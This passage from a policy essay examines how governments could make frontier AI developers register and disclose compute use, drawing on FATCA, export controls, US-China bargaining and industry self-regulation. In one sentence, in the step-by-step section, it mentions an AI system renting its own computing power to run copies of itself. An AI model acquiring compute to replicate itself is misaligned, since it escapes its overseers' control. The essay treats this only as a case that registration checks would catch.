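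China has its own AI chips, cloud companies and leading developers, although its chip output is still small. It can also retaliate because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machines. It produces nearly all newly mined gallium as well, which some chips require.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that suppliers may not sell American technology to without a licence. A listed company could avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop this with the Affiliates Rule. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), would automatically apply the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. If one listed company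 owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, the firm would be covered.

China responded on 9 October with export controls on rare earths that also applied outside its borders. A factory in another country would have needed a Chinese licence to export some goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. The rule resembled the American one on chips made abroad.

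The two presidents met in South Korea three weeks later and agreed to ease their export controls. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, while China suspended its October controls worldwide and agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium and several other minerals to American users. The firm noted that BIS could restore the rule at short notice and might keep using it in negotiations.

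The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China extended its own suspension to the same date (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). It also gave 16 American organisations another two months' relief from its export blacklist (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September, the presidents had agreed to extend their trade truce by two months (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

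A week after the extension, the United States issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)), and its foreign ministry complained of "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺 (2026), in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). But on 24 November the commerce ministry extended until 27 January the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Its ban on sales to the American military stayed in force.

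China may care more about the truce than about rented chips, or it may be saving its response for January, when both suspensions run out. Either way, the United States suspended a rule about who owns a company in return for minerals. An AI disclosure scheme needs the same kind of rule to find the developer behind a subsidiary. A condition that existed only in BIS regulations could be traded away the same way, though a duty passed by Congress would be harder to trade away.

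### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia are two of the five countries singled out in the November rule. Stan notes that companies from countries that tolerate evasion could be put on the Entity List. Both governments decided within days to cooperate to a limited extent.

Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's recorded revenue in 2025, but only about 1 percent of the chips were used there. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected Singapore to manage any loss of transit trade, but was more concerned about the chips its own companies use. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against companies that used Singapore to get around those controls and could help American officials make checks. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work out arrangements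 for "trusted access" to American technology.

American officials had already made such a check in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, but the United States did not blacklist the company until 17 months later. A host government's permission to inspect is therefore less useful than a regular report on who uses the chips.

Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Two days after BIS issued the rule, Malaysia told its data centres to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It also asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government has since ordered operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects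 not to deal with Megaspeed and six related companies.

On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He asked how Malaysia could enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysian officials wanted to track shipments in a public registry.

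The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other investors from making chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking mostly about chip factories, which the rule on data centres does not directly address, but the principle would matter for data centres too.

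A duty to disclose would fit Anwar's limit better than a ban. Malaysia could require every large data centre to report all its large customers, whether American, Chinese or Malaysian, without turning any away. Chinese customers might still leave if they expected the US government to see their names, so Malaysia would want a say in how the reports were used.

### When two laws conflict

Swiss banks could not comply with FATCA without breaking Swiss secrecy law. A provider reporting on AI developers would face several similar laws.

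China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Fines can reach five million yuan, or about $700,000, and the authorities can close the business. Under separate rules, the commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. If someone obeys the foreign law anyway, a company harmed as a result can sue for damages in a Chinese court. So if BIS made an American cloud company with servers in Shanghai name its Chinese customers, the company might have to break either American or Chinese law.

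European law is less of an obstacle, because data protection would apply mainly to details about directors and owners. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only under an international agreement, such as a treaty, although a company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. Transfers made under an agreement can still be challenged. In 2023 Belgium's data protection authority ruled it unlawful to send the United States the bank data of some "accidental Americans", who were citizens by birth but had little connection to the country. A Brussels court annulled the ruling that December.

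Developers' main objection is that disclosure could expose their trade secrets. A French developer may trust the AI Office with the size of its next training run but not an American agency that works closely with its American competitors.

FATCA's agreements with other governments suggest that each government could collect data from firms on its own territory and pass on a summary. The French developer's cloud provider would report exact chip-hours, dates and owners to a European authority. The authority would then send its partners a short record with the developer's name and registration number, stating that it had finished a run of between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in the first half of the year. The provider would not break any law, and partners that wanted more detail would have to ask the European authority. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information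 with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

The arrangement would work for China only if the Chinese government wanted it to, since the authority that could approve the summary could also leave a developer out of it. Bank reporting has the same weakness, but omitting one AI developer out of perhaps ten would matter more than omitting one bank account out of millions. Partners could compare a government's summaries with chip exports to its territory, though this would reveal little about clusters of Chinese-made chips.

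China has given way in a similar conflict before. For more than a decade it kept American inspectors from examining the work of Chinese auditors whose clients sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those clients from American exchanges. The two governments signed an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the US audit regulator said it had full access. The Chinese companies badly wanted American investors. Chinese AI developers similarly want American chips, but the United States already denies them most of the best ones, so it has less left to threaten them with.

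### What other governments would want in return

Seven of the 11 large developers counted earlier are American, so the United States would have the most to report, but no federal rule requires the information. New York and California collect some of it, but the Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for any binding agreement they make with a foreign government. Partner governments would also remember that the United States never delivered the comparable bank data it promised in its FATCA agreements.

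This matters less to governments that mainly want chips. Singapore wants a reliable supply for its companies, and Malaysia wants the same, along with the importers' names. The United States would give up little by sharing the names, and they would help Malaysia run a register. American export law generally keeps licensing information confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release it if that serves the national interest.

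The EU would want information about American models that fall outside the AI Act because they are not on its market. For example, it would be valuable for the AI Office to know that an American company was training a very large model for internal use. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, since American companies would not volunteer this information for long if their rivals withheld theirs.

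China would want export controls eased in return, which the United States is unlikely to do for a list of training runs. China would also be cautious about sending Washington a list of its largest clusters, because the list could help American officials find smuggled chips.

### Pressure, a club or a bargain with Beijing

Supporters of starting with American pressure can point to tax, where the CRS came only after FATCA. Pressure is also quick. The November rule took effect three days after BIS announced it, and Malaysia had told its data centres to comply before then. American leverage will probably shrink as China makes more chips, which is a reason to use it soon.

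But the United States has mostly used this leverage to keep chips from China, so other governments would doubt that a disclosure condition had a different purpose. They would doubt it less if the condition also applied to American data centres and if compliance brought easier access to chips.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a club of countries in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI oversight and certify the countries that enforced them, rather than certifying companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop exporting AI chips to them. This would give governments a reason to regulate their own developers, because one careless developer could lead to trade restrictions on the whole country.

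Aviation already works partly this way. A United Nations agency sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet them. In 2019 the FAA downgraded Malaysia, whose airlines could not add routes to the United States until Malaysia regained its rating in 2022. Because the United States was enforcing an international standard, its penalty was easier to accept than a purely American rule would have been.

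The best argument for joining the club is that members would help write the rules and would receive information as well as send it. The United States would be hard to fit in. An honest assessor could hardly certify a country with no federal disclosure duty, but without American chips the club would have little to withhold from non-members. The EU never put the United States on its tax blacklist, even though the country stayed outside the CRS, and members of an AI club would be tempted to make the same exception. Congress would have to act first, or the members would have to accept state laws as a temporary substitute.

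A bargain with Beijing would target developers that neither pressure nor a club can fully reach. Three of the 11 developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese, and only their government can reliably make them disclose models that they use solely in China. It could extend its existing filing system to cover those models. Both governments also have an interest in knowing about a dangerous accident in the other's country.

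The US and China have made a small start on AI cooperation. At the September summit they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would use a new dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit he said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

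Rival governments have exchanged limited information before. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where it would land, but not the missile's design. A similar agreement on AI might cover only the existence and approximate size of training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

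Each side could check missile notices with satellites and radar, which detect even unannounced launches. A training run is much harder to see from outside, so a government could announce nine runs and leave out a tenth. A US-Chinese agreement would therefore be most useful for accidents, which both governments have some reason to report. It would be a weak way to count developers unless each side also accepted checks on its data centres. The two governments are unlikely to agree to that soon, since they renew their trade truce two months at a time.

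## What would a working scheme look like, and how many developers would it reach?

Governments that want disclosure could start without an agreement between the United States and China. Suppose the United States, the EU and the main countries that host data centres take part, and China does not. Suppose also that Congress passes a law on chips sold and rented inside the United States, which export rules cannot cover. The participants would first have to agree on who must register.

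### Compute, capability or spending

Most laws set their thresholds by training compute. This worked for pre-training because, as Caputo (2025) explains, the size of a run also roughly predicted what the model could do.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. OpenAI's small o1-mini model of 2024 outperformed many larger models at coding, yet its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also do better when given more time on a question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed runs, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning after release.

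A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory rules based on what models can do (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senator Warner's bill takes the same approach, and King & Spalding note that a board at NIST would write and revise the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability trigger rewards developers for not testing their models. A developer that discovers its model can help build a weapon would have to register, while one that never ran the test would not. Cloud providers and chip sellers also could not apply such a trigger.

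Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and the rule spares start-ups. It also covers dangers that aren't tied to one model, such as the theft of a secret training method. But it would probably miss four of the 12 developers that Epoch AI lists as having trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. A cloud provider would also struggle to tell which customers meet the threshold, because it sees a customer's computing bill but not its payroll.

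Compute is the best of the three for registration because intermediaries can measure it. The objection that a compute threshold would eventually cover too many firms is serious if the law requires audits and safety plans, but much less so if it requires only a registration form. Lawmakers could reserve the audits and safety plans for companies above the spending threshold.

A developer would therefore have to register if it planned to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP across all stages of training, or if it used more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to develop general-purpose models. The second test would cover efficient developers that stay below the first threshold. The authority could also designate a company that had clearly arranged its affairs to avoid registration, as *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests for a related scheme.

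### The scheme step by step

| Step | Rule | Tax feature copied | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer names its owners, group companies and large models, and gets a number the same day | FATCA registration number | The authority checks the owners afterwards, because shell companies obtained FATCA numbers |
| What the number unlocks | Large amounts of compute, large chip orders, and listing in app stores, cloud marketplaces and hosting sites | Payers checking the IRS list | Several kinds of business check it, not only those making payments |
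| Reports | Compute providers report chip-hours, dates and sites for every customer above 500,000 H100 chip-hours a year | CRS account reports | Reports are quarterly, and the developer gets a copy |
| Penalties | A 30 percent surcharge, then no extra capacity, then refusal | FATCA withholding and account closure | The surcharge is refundable once the developer registers |
| Safe harbour | A provider that checked the number and reported correctly is not liable for what the developer did | Protection under the IGAs | It does not cover a provider that turns away registered customers |
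| Appeal | An independent official rules within five working days, and service continues meanwhile | None | New |
| Exchange | The developer's home authority gets the full report, and other partners get a name, a number and a size band | CRS exchange | Partners do not see exact figures |

Reports have to be quarterly because a developer can finish a large training run in a month. An annual report, like those under the CRS, could arrive after the model was on sale.

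The number should belong to a company or person the authority can identify. Egan and Heim saw another use for this check, since an AI system trying to rent its own computing power, for example to run copies of itself, would fail it.

The penalties rise in steps so that a late form does not stop a training run. On a 10^25 FLOP run that costs $17 million, the surcharge would be about $5 million. A company with billions of dollars might pay it, so after 30 days the provider would supply no extra chips, and after 90 days it would end the service.

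Providers need a penalty too. One that ignores the rule for a customer keeps its profit on the contract, so the penalty deters it only when

chance of being caught × penalty > profit.

At a 30 percent profit margin, a penalty equal to the contract's full value deters violations only if the authority catches more than 30 percent of them. If the penalty is three times the contract's value, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

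Companies that train on their own chips would report their own use, and chip sellers would report any order above about 3,000 H100s. The authority could compare both reports with electricity use. A second Warner bill, S.5054, would require data centres that need 25 megawatts or more to publish their electricity use every year, according to King & Spalding. That much power can run roughly 18,000 H100s, so a smaller site could still train a 10^25 FLOP model without appearing in the published figures.

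### One developer and one wrong report

A hypothetical Dutch company called Tern, with 90 employees, plans to rent 3,000 H100s from a Norwegian provider for 100 days. That comes to 7.2 million chip-hours, about 10^25 FLOP and $18 million.

Tern fills in the form, names its owners and receives a number. The provider looks up the number before signing the contract. After each quarter, the provider reports Tern's chip-hours to the Norwegian authority, which sends them to Tern's authority in the EU. Japan and the United States learn only that a registered company called Tern has completed a run of between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

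A Swedish reseller that rents 1,500 H100s to several small customers then wrongly enters Tern's number for all of them, having copied it from the public list. In one quarter this adds 3.3 million chip-hours to Tern's record, 46 percent more than Tern declared. The authority might reasonably suspect that Tern is hiding a second model.

Tern's copy of the report names a provider it has never used, so Tern objects. The reseller cannot produce a contract, so the authority deletes the entry and asks the reseller who its customers really were. If Tern had not received a copy and been able to appeal, the authority might have suspended its number, and the surcharge would have cost Tern about $1.6 million a month.

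Public numbers are easy for others to use wrongly, as this case shows. The authority could prevent most such errors by letting developers confirm each new provider on the register before any report counts against them.

### How many developers it would reach

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have reached that threshold. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list is a minimum. Epoch AI does not record where each developer trained its models, so the table uses company statements and press reports about the developers' chips.

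| Developer (number of models) | Compute | Chips | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (8), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2) | Rented | American | United States |
| Mistral (2) | Rented | American | France |
| Meta (2), xAI (2) | Own | Bought from American firms | United States |
| Google (6), Nvidia (1) | Own | Own design | United States |
| Aramco, the Saudi oil company (1) | Own | Bought from American firms | Saudi Arabia |
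| Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1) | Own, or rented in China | Mostly American | China |
| Huawei (1) | Own | Own design | China |

The estimate assumes that Chinese cloud companies do not report. It also assumes that a chip seller reaches only the developers that buy chips from it, because it does not know who its cloud customers serve. A distributor reaches any developer that offers a model through another company's app store, marketplace or hosting site. This includes Google, because its apps are in Apple's store, but not Aramco, which is assumed to keep its model for its own use.

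| Intermediary | Developers reached, of 12 | Range | Models, of 33 | Share of known compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers alone | 4 (33%) | 4 to 6 | 17 (52%) | 39% |
| Chip sellers alone | 3 (25%) | 3 to 5 | 5 (15%) | 48% |
| Distributors alone | 10 (83%) | 8 to 11 | 31 (94%) | 98% |
| All together | 11 (92%) | 9 to 12 | 32 (97%) | 99% |

The upper figure for cloud providers adds xAI, which rented chips for an earlier model, and ByteDance, which also rents chips abroad. The upper figure for chip sellers adds Google and ByteDance, which buy some chips from Nvidia. For distributors and for the whole scheme, the lower figures assume that ByteDance and Zhipu refuse to register, and the upper figures assume that Huawei registers to publish a model on an American site. Compute figures exist for only 25 of the 33 models, and xAI's Grok-3 accounts for 37 percent of the total.

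The 92 percent figure is misleading because most of it comes from distributors, which see a model only once it is finished. Cloud providers and chip sellers together reach seven of the 12 developers (58 percent) early enough to warn anyone. American law could also require Google and Nvidia to report their own training runs, which would bring the total to nine (75 percent).

The list is also out of date. Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot may have crossed the threshold since mid-2025, which would bring the total to 17. All five offer models through other companies, so the scheme would reach 16 of the 17, or 94 percent. But Epoch AI counts only models that developers have disclosed, and developers that release nothing are the hardest to find. If there were three more such developers and the scheme missed all three, coverage would fall to 16 of 20, or 80 percent.

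Coverage then depends largely on the Chinese developers. If all five that distributors could reach refused to register, the scheme would cover 11 of 20 developers, or 55 percent. If three registered to keep their foreign users, it would cover 14, or 70 percent, which is probably the best single guess. Reaching 90 percent would require covering 18, including at least four of the six Chinese developers.

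The scheme's coverage is higher when measured by compute. Chinese developers account for only 7 percent of the known compute on Epoch AI's list, so the scheme would cover about 93 percent even if none of them registered. This figure also leaves out secret models.

### The cost to small and open developers

After FATCA, some banks decided that ordinary American customers were not worth serving. Cloud providers could decide the same about small AI customers. If checking a customer costs a provider $5,000 a year and the provider earns a 30 percent margin, the customer has to spend about $17,000 a year to cover the check. If the provider also fears a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 million fine for a mistake in the file, the customer has to spend $50,000 a year, which is more than many university groups and start-ups spend.

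The 500,000 chip-hour limit largely avoids this, because a customer at that level pays about $1.25 million a year, which gives the provider a strong reason to keep it. Providers would not have to run any new checks on customers below the limit. Fines should also apply only when a provider skips the check, not when it makes an honest mistake.

Open-weight developers often earn little from a model and cannot track what happens to its copies. If copies could carry the original model's registration number, registering would take these developers about an hour.

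Thomas would require much more of foreign open-weight models. American companies could deploy only those on a registry of cleared models. The government would pay for the first tests, but if a model failed, whoever submitted it would pay for the next round. Deployers would have to attest that they had not weakened the model's safeguards. These are reasonable precautions for a dangerous model, but a small project abroad might find nobody willing to submit its model.

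Lawmakers may also add duties to a register once it exists. A ten-person project would be right to hesitate to register if doing so could mean paying for an audit next year. Lawmakers could specify that registration alone triggers no other duty, and start the heavier duties at Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold.

The IRS collected millions of bank reports and examined 12 of the 405 nonfilers it had singled out. An AI authority would receive far fewer reports, perhaps several thousand a year, and could read them all. But it would need staff who could tell whether a developer's explanation made sense. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) similarly argues that pre-release testing constrains developers only as far as the evaluators are able to carry it out.

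Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Twenty engineers at that rate and 40 analysts at $200,000 each would cost $28 million a year. He proposes funding a regulator with a levy on compute providers. A levy of 0.03 percent on $100 billion of spending would cover this cost. The authority should also publish how many mismatches it found and how many it followed up, so that Congress would not have to wait for an audit.

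### A FINRA for AI

The main alternative to this scheme is a body that the developers run themselves, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. According to the Cato Institute, brokers help write FINRA's rules, FINRA inspects brokers and can expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the rules and has the final say on important decisions. Expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA.

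In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight, with a board of independent technical experts (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). Thomas reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead with an AI safety standards body without the government and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, which they call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors (金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026)).

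The White House has chosen voluntary promises as well. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

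Even if all six joined the new body, it would cover six of the 17 developers counted above, or 35 percent, and regulators already know those six best. Voluntary groups also miss some leading developers. In April, xAI was the only major laboratory outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, according to Lawfare.

The number of members also matters. FINRA supervises more than 3,200 firms (InvestmentNews' *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*), so it can expel one without losing much of its budget or expertise. In a body with a dozen members, each might pay a twelfth of the costs and so have more influence over it. Thomas's levy on compute providers would reduce that influence, and he would also give independent governors a majority on the board.

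Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, takes a milder view, concluding from finance that such bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would instead put a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. A revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and unlike the earlier version, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

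A self-regulatory body would probably be better than a register at judging models, because its staff could come from the industry and earn industry pay, but it would be worse at finding developers that don't join.

The scheme would need a way to compel developers to join. Thomas would have Congress require membership for any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP, and forbid cloud companies from offering foreign models that the body had not certified. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed that threshold. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the government could limit its AI purchases to companies that follow the body's standards. That would put pressure on OpenAI and Google, but not on a developer that sells nothing to the government.

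Cloud providers could also refuse any large customer that was not a member of the industry body, which would need no new regulator. But Google would then both help run the body and rent chips to its rivals, so a new developer could lose its computing power because of a decision by its competitors. It would be safer for a government to issue the registration number, as the IRS does for banks, and for the industry body to write the tests.
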